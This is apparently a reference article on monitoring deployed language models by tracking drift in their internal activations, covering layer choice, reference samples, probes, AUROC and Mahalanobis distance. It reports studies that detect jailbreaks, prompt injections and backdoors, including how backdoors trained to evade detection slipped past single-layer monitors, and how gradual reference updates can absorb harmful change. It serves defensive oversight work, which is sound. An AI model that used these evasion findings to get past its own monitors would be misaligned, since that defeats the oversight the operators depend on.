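# Statistical monitoring of activation distributions in deployed language models

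## Activation distributions and how they drift

Statistical monitoring of activation distributions is a way to supervise a language model while it serves users. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any words. An operator who hosts the model can record some of these activations, describe how they usually vary, and raise an alarm when new traffic departs from that description. Factories use the same idea, called statistical process control, to track measurements from a production line.

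Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, applies the idea to deployed language models. For Xie, the central question is whether the system "has entered a new regime". Xie proposes monitoring mainly the visible prompts and responses, and treats internal numbers as an optional refinement because they are specific to one model and many analysts cannot access them. An operator who hosts the model, however, can read these numbers before the first word of the response appears.

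### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's existing vector, so the vector at any point is the sum of the initial vector and all the block outputs so far.

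Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with introducing the idea. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes the residual stream as the standard place to read a model's internal state. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token.

These vectors are large. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version. The model therefore produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a request of 1,000 tokens.

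What determines an activation can be written as a function:

*a* = *f*(*x*; *θ*, *s*)

Here *x* is the text up to and including the token, *θ* stands for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and *s* is the serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model. If the weights and the serving stack stay fixed, the same text gives the same activation, apart from small numerical effects. The randomness that users notice in chatbots comes later, when the software draws the next token from the probabilities the model computed. The drawn token affects later activations only by becoming part of the text.

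Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Almost every new prompt therefore produces a vector that the operator has never recorded, so a monitor cannot treat novelty as a warning sign. The useful measurement is how far the vector lies from the usual ones.

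The numerical effects come from rounding. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order gives a slightly different total. Khatri measured the effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) by running identical text through three models at several batch sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved the activation vector at the end of the prompt by about 1% of the vector's length, in no consistent direction. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the three models gave bit-for-bit identical vectors at that position in at least 99.9% of cases.

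Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text. In the same bfloat16 comparison, the first generated token differed in 2.1% of paired runs, and the twentieth differed in a quarter of them. Once two runs have generated different text, their activations differ far more than rounding alone would explain.

### From single requests to a distribution

Suppose an operator keeps one activation per request, taken from layer 16 at the last token of the prompt. Ten thousand requests then give ten thousand points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The distribution of activations describes where these points fall and how often. Points from requests for Python code tend to lie near one another, and points from requests for recipes lie somewhere else. Collecting the points in live service takes some care because one pass through the model mixes tokens from many users, so the recording software must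 match each row of numbers to its request, as Khatri describes.

Monitoring needs two separate samples of normal traffic, a reference sample and a calibration sample. The operator uses the activations in the reference sample to build the drift score, which measures how far an activation, or a batch of them, lies from normal. The operator uses the calibration sample only to set the alarm threshold. The operator assumes that the traffic in both samples is normal, since nobody has checked every request.

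The two samples must be separate because a score fitted to some data makes those data look too typical. A threshold set on them would be too low, and fresh normal traffic would cross it too often. When data are scarce, the same examples can be used for both purposes by leaving out one at a time, refitting on the rest, and scoring the missing one. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does this with 200 clean examples, refitting only the final step of its score each time. The target was alarms on 10% of clean inputs, but the averages in the main tests were between 12.5% and 15.7% across four models, so the threshold was still somewhat too low.

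A monitor can check new requests one at a time or in windows. A window is a batch of recent requests, perhaps an hour's worth, that the operator compares as a group with the reference sample.

### Where drift comes from

Drift is any change in the distribution of activations relative to the reference sample. Given the function above, it can come only from a change in the texts, the weights or the serving stack. The texts consist of what users send and what the operator's system places around it. Xie lists retrieval systems, tools, user feedback and refusal policies separately, but each affects the activations through the text, the weights or the serving stack.

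Activation distributions can drift because users constantly change the mix of requests. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that programming was a more common topic than games on weekdays, and that this reversed at weekends. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found a slower change in Bing Copilot, where simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks over six months of 2024. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the shift came from newcomers who used the product differently.

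Automated use can change traffic much faster. Hicke and Tomlinson also examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found huge spikes in daily volume from prompts that repeated one template for tasks such as translation. Such prompts would probably form a dense new cluster of harmless points in a record of activations.

New weights change the function a model computes, and faults in the serving stack can change it even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such fault from August 2025. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the responses got worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour.

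Changes like this happen often enough that outside tests detect them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test that repeatedly samples the probabilities a model assigns to its first output token. The test found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of commercial endpoints.

A model's activations can drift when its context changes, even if the model stays the same. Besides the user's messages, the context includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), retrieved documents and tool outputs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such changes from spring 2026. In one, engineers added a system-prompt instruction that limited the length of responses, and a later evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. In the other, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour,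 after which the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic confirmed that its inference layer, the part that runs the model, was unaffected. The activations must have differed because the model was reading different text.

Small differences in context can change a model's answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports an experiment in which several chatbots answered the same questions day after day. For every model, scores differed more from one day to the next than between runs on the same day, most likely because the order of the questions had changed.

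A drift score registers all of these causes alike, and separating a changed model from changed traffic takes further tests.

### Outliers, population shifts and changed behaviour

People use "drift" to mean a single unusual case, a shift of the whole population, or a change in what the model does, and each can occur without the others.

An outlier is a single unusual case. Suppose that on a service where nearly everyone writes in modern English, one user pastes in a page of medieval Icelandic and asks for a translation. The resulting activation lies far from the reference sample, but the other requests that day are typical, and the model translates the page just as it would have a month earlier.

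A population shift can happen without any outliers. On weekends, for example, requests about games make up a larger share of Copilot's traffic, but the requests themselves are ordinary and the model handles them as before.

Outliers and population shifts require different tests, as an invented example shows. On one coordinate of the activation, programming requests average +1 and games requests average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. If programming makes up 60% of normal traffic and games the rest, the overall mean is 0.2 and the overall standard deviation is 1.1. At the weekend the shares reverse and the mean falls to −0.2. Each weekend request still looks normal on its own, but the mean of a 1,000-request window has a standard error of only about 0.035, so the shift of 0.4 is more than eleven standard errors. By contrast, a single request with the value 12 in a normal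 window lies almost eleven standard deviations from the overall mean, but it moves the window's mean by only about 0.012, which is well within chance variation.

Behaviour can change without any change in the recorded activations. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) measures behavioural change without using activations, by holding the condition fixed, collecting the model's responses at two times, and computing the distance between the two distributions of responses. This measure would detect one of the faults in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. The company had released new code for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, which exposed a compiler bug that sometimes caused the most probable token to be dropped. Because the model computes its activations before a token is chosen, activations at the end of the same prompts would have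 been identical with or without the bug, even though the responses got worse. An operator who also recorded activations during the response might have noticed a change, because the model reads the wrongly chosen tokens as it continues.

### Probes and drift scores

Developers can also monitor activations for one named property, such as deception or a request for harmful content, by training a small classifier called a probe on labelled activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant (*w* · *a* + *b*). The weights are trained so that the total is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers, and that the two made uncorrelated errors.

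A probe requires examples of the problem, so someone must have anticipated it, whereas a drift score requires only normal traffic. A linear probe measures movement only along a single direction *w*, so any movement at right angles to *w* leaves its result unchanged. A drift score can respond to movement in many directions, including harmless ones.

### False alarms, detections and AUROC

A probe's output and a drift score are both numbers, and the operator raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold. The table shows invented drift scores for ten normal requests and four real problems, and the number of alarms at each of three thresholds.

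| Requests | Drift scores | Above 2.5 | Above 3.0 | Above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 normal | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9, 3.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 problems | 1.7, 2.6, 3.1, 4.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real problems that do. At a threshold of 2.5, the FPR is 20% (2 out of 10) and the TPR is 75% (3 out of 4). Raising the threshold to 4.0 removes the false alarms but lowers the TPR to 25%.

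AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random problem case scores above a random normal case. The table has 4 problem cases and 10 normal cases, which makes 40 pairs. The problem case at 1.7 scores above five normal cases, the one at 2.6 above eight, the one at 3.1 above nine, and the one at 4.2 above all ten. The problem case therefore scores higher in 32 of the 40 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.80. A score unrelated to the problem would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

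Computing TPR and AUROC requires cases already known to be problems. Benchmarks provide these cases, but live traffic rarely does, and there is little evidence from live service. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on all kinds of machine-learning monitoring. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and nine evaluated it in live production.

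In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with several drift scores on the same benchmarks of harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. They fitted the drift scores to about 206,000 safe examples per model and gave the probe labelled unsafe examples as well. On Llama-3-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. Mahalanobis distance, a standard drift score that scales distance from the reference mean by how much the reference data vary in each direction, reached 0.913. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 5%, where the probe caught 90.5% of the unsafe cases and Mahalanobis distance caught 40.9%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained with labels for the kind of problem it was tested on.

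A drift score with a higher AUROC can still catch fewer unsafe cases when an operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. On Ministral 8B, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.829 for a one-class support vector machine, which also learns from safe data alone. But at an FPR of 5%, the support vector machine caught 69% of the unsafe cases, while Mahalanobis distance caught 46%.

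The choice of normal cases matters as much as the choice of method. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text absent from the reference sample, the AUROC of one of their drift scores fell below 0.5 on three of six models, meaning a random unsafe case was more likely to score below a random harmless one than above it.

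## Which layers, tokens and reference traffic to record

Few operators could store all 131 million activation values from a 1,000-token request, so they have to choose in advance which ones to record. A problem that is easy to detect at one layer or token may not show up at another.

### What early, middle and late layers encode

The first layers mostly carry information about individual words and local grammar. The middle layers add more of the context, so their vectors carry more information about meaning. The last few layers use this information to predict the next token.

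In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found the same order in anomaly scores. They fitted a normal distribution to the token vectors at each layer of three small language models, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences, and then scored new sentences by how improbable their vectors were. At the lower layers, the score largely tracked how rare each word was. In RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three models, grammatical errors ("the boy eat the sandwich") raised the score at earlier layers than mismatches of meaning ("the house eats the sandwich"). Well-formed but implausible sentences, such as one about a customer serving a waitress, did not raise it at any intermediate layer.

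A monitor that uses only early layers would tend to raise alarms on misspellings and rare product names. Some strange requests may not affect the score at any layer. The best of the 12 layers also depended on the model. It was layer 9 for BERT, 11 for RoBERTa and 6 for XLNet. In all three models, accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer, probably because that layer specialises in the training task.

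Several 2026 studies looked for the layers that best reveal jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Min and colleagues measured how the last prompt token's vector changed from each layer to the next, and where that change was most unusual. For prompts with gibberish suffixes and templates telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI, it was most unusual in the first six layers. For softer role-play prompts, it was most unusual between layers 3 and 12, and for undisguised harmful requests, between layers 12 and 23. The early signal therefore seems to come more from odd wording than from harmful content.

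In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) found that the signal was clearest at intermediate layers and weaker at the final one. They converted each token's intermediate vector into a next-token prediction and measured its uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B they focused on layer 22 of 32. Their test prompts came from collections of harmful requests, which probably explains why the signal appeared at deeper layers than it did for gibberish suffixes.

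In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a separate classifier at each layer of eight models, and the classifiers at early layers reliably separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Most of the jailbreaks used role-play or told the model to ignore its safety rules, so the classifiers may have succeeded by recognising stock phrases.

Min and colleagues also tested prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes) and backdoors (behaviours trained into the weights that a trigger activates). They report that injections shift activations most in the middle layers and backdoors in the later half, but their results include exceptions. When the injection was hidden in a question about code and asked for an unrelated task, late layers shifted most in three of four models.

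### One layer or a combined score

An operator who does not know which problem to expect can score many layers and combine the results. Min and colleagues put every layer's score on a common scale and measured how unusual the whole set of scores was, allowing for correlations between layers. They used 14 backdoors per model to compare this method with a score from the third-from-last layer alone.

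| Model | AUROC, early layers | AUROC, middle layers | AUROC, late layers | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 8.2% | 6.8% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, late layers did best on average, but the fixed late layer missed 70% of the triggered prompts for one backdoor whose signal was in the middle layers. The score that combined layers caught all of them. Combining layers can dilute a strong signal, though. On Llama-3, the combined score missed 30% of the prompts for one backdoor, while the single layer missed 0.5%. Combining layers also raised the false-positive rate by up to five percentage points.

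The combined score from all layers was harder to evade than the single-layer score. When the researchers trained three backdoors to avoid detection, the single-layer score missed between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts, while the combined score missed at most 15.5%. Under stronger training pressure, the combined score missed 76.5% of triggered prompts for one backdoor.

How the layer scores are combined also matters. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compares several methods on German text. With tweets as the normal data, one method raised the AUROC from 0.61 for the last layer to 0.99. With another German dataset, the same method lowered it from 0.97 to 0.85.

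Recording every layer may be unnecessary. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged different sets of layers in a 12-layer model and found little gain from using more than four, provided they picked the best four. An operator who cannot identify the best four can record a few layers spread across the model's depth.

### Which tokens to keep

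Recording one vector per request, at the last token of the prompt, uses the fewest resources. Through attention, this vector can include information from the whole prompt, and the operator has it before the response begins. In a chat model, the last token usually belongs to the template that opens the model's turn, so it is the same for every request and differences between the vectors come from the context. However, the model uses this vector to predict what comes next, so it may contain little information about a small detail in a long document.

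Averaging activations over all prompt tokens dilutes short anomalies. If the activations at 10 tokens in a 500-token prompt each shift by 20 units in the same direction, the mean shifts by only 0.4 units.

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compared the last token with the mean in a detector that matches new vectors against labelled harmful and harmless examples. The last token did better in three of four combinations of model and input type. For text, the mean was unusable because it raised alarms on more than 80% of harmless prompts. But for images on Gemma-3, the mean caught 76% of the 140 attacks in one collection, and the last token caught none.

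Chen, Bi and colleagues found a clear advantage for the mean on a different task, recognising text from an unfamiliar dataset. Averaging over all tokens and layers raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.993. Most of the gain came from differences in style and length. When the unfamiliar text differed mainly in topic, as with new categories of news, the AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.838.

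A mean also discards the order of the tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues found that the average uncertainty of the model's predictions did little to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The trend was more informative. Over the course of a jailbreak, uncertainty tended to fall in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma.

Another option is to score each token separately and keep the highest score, as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does for models that control robots. This avoids dilution, but long prompts have more chances to produce a high score. If each normal token had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 100-token prompt would raise a false alarm 10% of the time and a 2,000-token prompt 86% of the time.

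Some problems appear only once the model starts to respond. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for jailbreaks often resemble those for harmless prompts at the last prompt token, then diverge during the response. Its monitor smooths scores over eight tokens and requires three high readings in a row. It stopped most kinds of attack after 18 to 33 generated tokens, but needed about 86 for DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. By then a user may have seen part of a harmful answer, or an agent may have sent a short command. The monitor used examples of malicious requests, so a drift score built only from normal traffic might do worse.

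### Coordinates with very large values

In a few coordinates of the residual stream, values called massive activations can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that there are typically fewer than ten and that they fade in the last few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the values for a few tokens grow several hundredfold before passing into later layers. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate at a fixed position in each model controls whether they appear.

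These values can dominate a raw distance, which adds up the squared differences from the reference mean:

*d*² = Σ (*a*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)²

Suppose 4,095 coordinates vary with a standard deviation of 1, and one varies with a standard deviation of 100. On average, the large coordinate contributes 10,000 to the squared distance and the others together contribute 4,095. A problem that moves 100 ordinary coordinates by 3 units each adds 900, which is much smaller than the usual fluctuation in the large coordinate's contribution.

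Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference sample fixes this. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the squared distance for ordinary traffic averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The extra 900 is then a shift of about ten standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

Massive activations can also make a mean over tokens depend mostly on prompt length. If one token has a value of 1,500 and the others are near zero, the mean is about 15 for a 100-token prompt and 1.5 for a 1,000-token prompt. Operators can leave such tokens out of the mean and track them separately.

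### Compressing the vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference activations vary most. The operator keeps each vector's position along the first few hundred directions and discards the rest. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a variant of Mahalanobis distance that uses only these top directions.

PCA can discard the directions in which normal traffic hardly varies, which is where Min and colleagues found the most informative anomalies. One remedy is to also store the length of the part that PCA removed, which increases when a request moves in one of those directions. The best amount of compression also varies. Azov and colleagues' best settings kept 64, 128 or 512 components for text, depending on the model, and used no compression for images.

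Random projection multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix of random numbers. With 256 outputs, it typically changes the distance between two vectors by about 4%. The matrix does not depend on the reference sample, so the operator doesn't have to refit it when traffic changes. But each output mixes all the inputs, so larger variation in other directions can hide a small shift in a direction that normally varies little. Scaling the coordinates first reduces this problem.

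A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Each *v*ᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and *b* is a constant vector. Most of the strengths *f*ᵢ are zero. Reviewers can sometimes interpret the features, which is difficult with principal components. One score in the "Quirky" experiments counts the features that are active in a new example but were never active in trusted data. This count depends heavily on the size of the reference sample, because a small sample will lack many harmless but rare features. The autoencoder discards whatever its dictionary cannot represent, which may include the new behaviour an operator wants to find.

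### Building the reference sample

Published monitors use very different amounts of normal data. Min and colleagues used 200 examples, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a reference set of about 1,200 prompts, and Liu and colleagues used 8,000 harmless instructions. The amount needed depends partly on which statistics the score requires. Two hundred examples are enough to estimate each coordinate's standard deviation to within about 5%, but too few to estimate how 4,096 coordinates vary together.

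Covering rare traffic usually takes more data than computing the score does. If 0.5% of requests are in Polish, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five Polish requests. Tokens from the same request are closely related, so recording thousands of them does not replace recording more requests.

The reference sample must also match the service's traffic. Min and colleagues found that a reference built from general instructions did not carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code. Operators should sample every language and product, and cover several full weeks, since Copilot's traffic differed between weekdays and weekends. To cover small groups, they can take a fixed number of requests from every group, but they must then weight the groups by their actual shares of traffic when comparing whole windows.

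Different kinds of traffic may need separate references. Azov and colleagues found that text and images occupied different regions of the activation space. Suppose two groups of equal size are centred at −10 and +10 on one coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. A pooled reference has a mean of 0, so a request at 0 looks typical even though it lies ten standard deviations from both groups. Separate references avoid this error but leave fewer examples for each group. The operator should assign requests to references using reliable records, such as which product a request came from or whether it includes an image.

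The operator also needs a new reference whenever the model's weights change. Even with the same weights, a reference becomes outdated as users and products change, and Liu and colleagues expect their monitor to need periodic recalibration. But if the operator replaces the reference continuously, a slow harmful change becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal. Keeping an older, fixed sample alongside the recent one lets the operator detect such a change.

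Problem cases in the reference can hide later ones. Suppose normal values on one coordinate have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and problem cases lie at 10. If problem cases make up 1% of the reference, a new one is only 7 standard deviations from the reference mean, and if they make up 10%, it is fewer than 3 away. Min and colleagues found a related failure in two of their 56 backdoor tests, where the altered models showed the backdoor behaviour even on supposedly clean prompts. The combined score missed about 77% of the triggered prompts in those two tests. Excluding both tests lowers the share of attacks missed from 9.4% to 4.2% on Llama-3 and from 6.8% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B.

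Operators can reduce contamination of the reference traffic by removing requests that existing filters have flagged and by limiting how many requests come from one account. Strict filtering also removes harmless requests that resemble problematic ones, so similar requests may raise false alarms later.

Privacy rules may also limit what operators can keep. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that one can in principle recover a prompt from a model's activations, so activations need the same protection as user text. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors structured stand-ins for user data in a service with hundreds of millions of users. They can reveal changes in traffic but don't directly show what the model computed.

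### Choosing a layer without tuning on the test incidents

Scoring past incidents at every layer and keeping the best layer makes detection look better than it is. With ten incidents, the AUROC of a layer that carries no information has a standard error of about 0.09. If 32 such layers varied independently, the best would average about 0.69 by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

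Researchers avoid this by choosing the layer on separate examples. *Hiding in Plain Text* describes using 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts to pick the layer where the gap between the two groups' average scores is largest relative to the spread of the scores. Azov and colleagues chose layers on entirely different collections from those in the final test. Even so, the setting they chose for images on Gemma-3 detected 99% of the attacks in one test collection and none of the 140 in another.

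Operators with few labelled problems can create test cases by putting public jailbreaks into the service's own templates, loading the wrong system prompt, or running the model with less precise weights. They should use these cases to choose the layers and record the choice before scoring the real incidents, which they should do only once. All requests from one incident should go in either the selection set or the test set, since near-copies in both would make the test too easy.

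### A recording specification for a customer-service model

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that can look up orders. It uses a 32-layer model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. Customers write by web chat or email in English, German or Spanish, and some attach photographs. The retailer might write the following specification.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Layers | 5, 13, 22 and 28 |
| Tokens | Last prompt token; mean over text returned by the order system; mean over each block of 50 generated tokens |
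| Scaling | Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference sample; leave tokens with massive activations out of the means |
| Compression | 256 principal components plus the length of the discarded part, fitted separately for each layer and token type |
| Reference sample | Four full weeks: 5,000 text-only requests for each of the six pairs of language and channel, plus 5,000 requests with photographs |
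| Exclusions | Staff tests, requests flagged by existing filters, and more than five requests from one customer |
| Calibration sample | The following two weeks, under the same rules but with different customers |
| Labels | Time, language, channel, photographs, prompt length, and versions of the weights, system prompt and serving software |
| Renewal | Monthly review; new samples whenever the weights change; old samples kept for comparison where privacy rules allow |

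The four layers are at different depths, and none is the final layer. The separate mean over text from the order system is meant to catch injected instructions, whose effect a mean over the whole prompt could dilute.

A German email might produce a 900-token prompt, including an order record, and a 200-token response. At each of four layers, the system records one vector for the last prompt token, one for the order record and four for the response. The 24 vectors have 257 numbers each, so the system records 6,168 numbers instead of about 144 million. The monitor compares each vector with those from the same layer and token type in the German email reference.

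## Scoring single activations with Mahalanobis distance

The monitor must turn each recorded vector into a drift score. A standard choice is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the reference mean, relative to how much normal traffic varies in that direction. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on finding defects in manufactured products, describes this distance as a classical tool for detecting outliers.

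### The formula and a worked example

The distance of an activation *x* from the reference sample is

*d*(*x*) = √( (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) )

Here *x* is the recorded vector, not the text that produced it. *μ* is the mean of the reference sample, so *x* − *μ* is the deviation from that mean. *Σ* is the sample's covariance matrix, a square table whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries show how each pair of coordinates varies together. The symbol ⁻¹ means the inverse of the matrix, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the variance. The symbol ᵀ turns the column of deviations into a row, so the whole product is a single number. With one coordinate, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations from the mean.

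Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, since both have a squared distance of 8. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

(2, 2): (4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2

(2, −2): (4 + 4 + 2 × 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80

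The point (2, −2) scores much higher because it breaks the usual pattern. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would not distinguish the two points, because both standard deviations are 1 and both points would still score 8.

The distance can also be written in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions that PCA finds:

*d*² = Σ *y*ᵢ² / *σ*ᵢ²

Here *y*ᵢ is the deviation along component *i*, and *σ*ᵢ² is the reference sample's variance along that component. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which the coordinates rise together and 0.1 along the other, so the two squared distances are 8/1.9 and 8/0.1. A small deviation in a direction where normal traffic hardly varies can add more to the squared distance than a large deviation elsewhere.

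Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues tested the score on requests to dialogue systems in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). On a dataset with 150 supported types of request, they measured the distance to the nearest type's mean in a version of RoBERTa they had trained to recognise those types. The AUROC for detecting unsupported requests was 0.984. At the threshold that caught 95% of unsupported requests, the score also flagged 6.8% of supported ones, compared with 11.6% for a score based on the classifier's confidence. Euclidean distance did much worse. The errors included requests close in meaning to a supported type, such as asking to read a friend's text message when the system could only send messages.

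### The link to Gaussian likelihood

Mahalanobis distance is closely related to the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, then

−log(likelihood of *x*) = ½ *d*(*x*)² + a constant

The constant is the same for every request, so ranking requests by distance also ranks them by how improbable they are under the fitted distribution.

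The Gaussian assumption also implies how large the distance should be. With 100 dimensions and exact values for *μ* and *Σ*, the squared distance of normal activations averages 100, has a standard deviation of about 14, and exceeds about 149 once in a thousand cases. An operator who trusted the assumption could set a threshold of 149 on the squared distance and expect an FPR of 0.1%.

Real activations don't follow the rule, partly because of massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these occur mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. If a coordinate is 0 in 99.5% of recorded vectors and 1,000 in the rest, its mean is 5 and its variance is 4,975. Each time the large value occurs, that coordinate alone adds 995²/4,975 = 199 to the squared distance, so one normal request in 200 would cross the threshold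 of 149, even if the other coordinates were Gaussian.

A coordinate that is large on almost every input causes less trouble, because subtracting the mean removes most of its value. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes such coordinates in the last layer of many models, where they help the model predict common words.

The operator should therefore set the threshold from the calibration sample rather than the Gaussian formula. With 10,000 normal requests and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the operator sets the threshold so that ten of the distances exceed it. Ten cases are enough to estimate the threshold only roughly. The distance can still rank requests usefully even when the Gaussian formula gives the wrong probabilities.

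### Estimating the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. For example, 200 vectors span at most 199 dimensions once their mean is subtracted. In the remaining 3,897 or more, the estimated variance is zero, and the distance formula would divide by zero.

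With only slightly more samples than dimensions, the distance can be calculated but is unreliable. The estimated covariance greatly understates the variance in some directions, so new normal requests score too high. For Gaussian data with *n* samples and *p* dimensions, the average squared distance of new normal requests is about *p*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 2) instead of *p*.

| Dimensions | Reference requests | Average with exact covariance | Average for new normal requests |
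|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 4,096 | about 22,700 |
| 4,096 | 206,000 | 4,096 | about 4,180 |
| 257 | 5,000 | 257 | about 271 |

The sample in the middle row is roughly the size of Chen and colleagues' reference sample. The last row matches the retailer's specification for each pair of language and channel. In every row, the reference requests' own scores average almost exactly *p*, so a threshold set on them would be too low.

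The simplest remedy is to set every correlation to zero and keep only the variances. Min and colleagues did this within each layer, which is why 200 clean examples were enough. They then estimated the correlations between layers, which involve only 28 to 48 scores. With a threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, the monitor caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that used a role-play template and 65.5% to 99% of those with gibberish suffixes, depending on the model. It caught every prompt injection written in ordinary text. For malicious code hidden in a question about code, the detection rate ranged from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

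Shrinkage is a compromise between keeping all the correlations and keeping none. It blends the estimated matrix *S* with a simpler one:

*Σ* = (1 − *λ*)*S* + *λvI*

Here *v* is the average variance of the coordinates, *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and *λ* lies between 0 and 1. Any *λ* above 0 gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists. In the two-dimensional example, *λ* = 0.5 changes the squared distances from 4.2 and 80 to 5.5 and 14.5. At *λ* = 1 both are 8, and the score is Euclidean distance.

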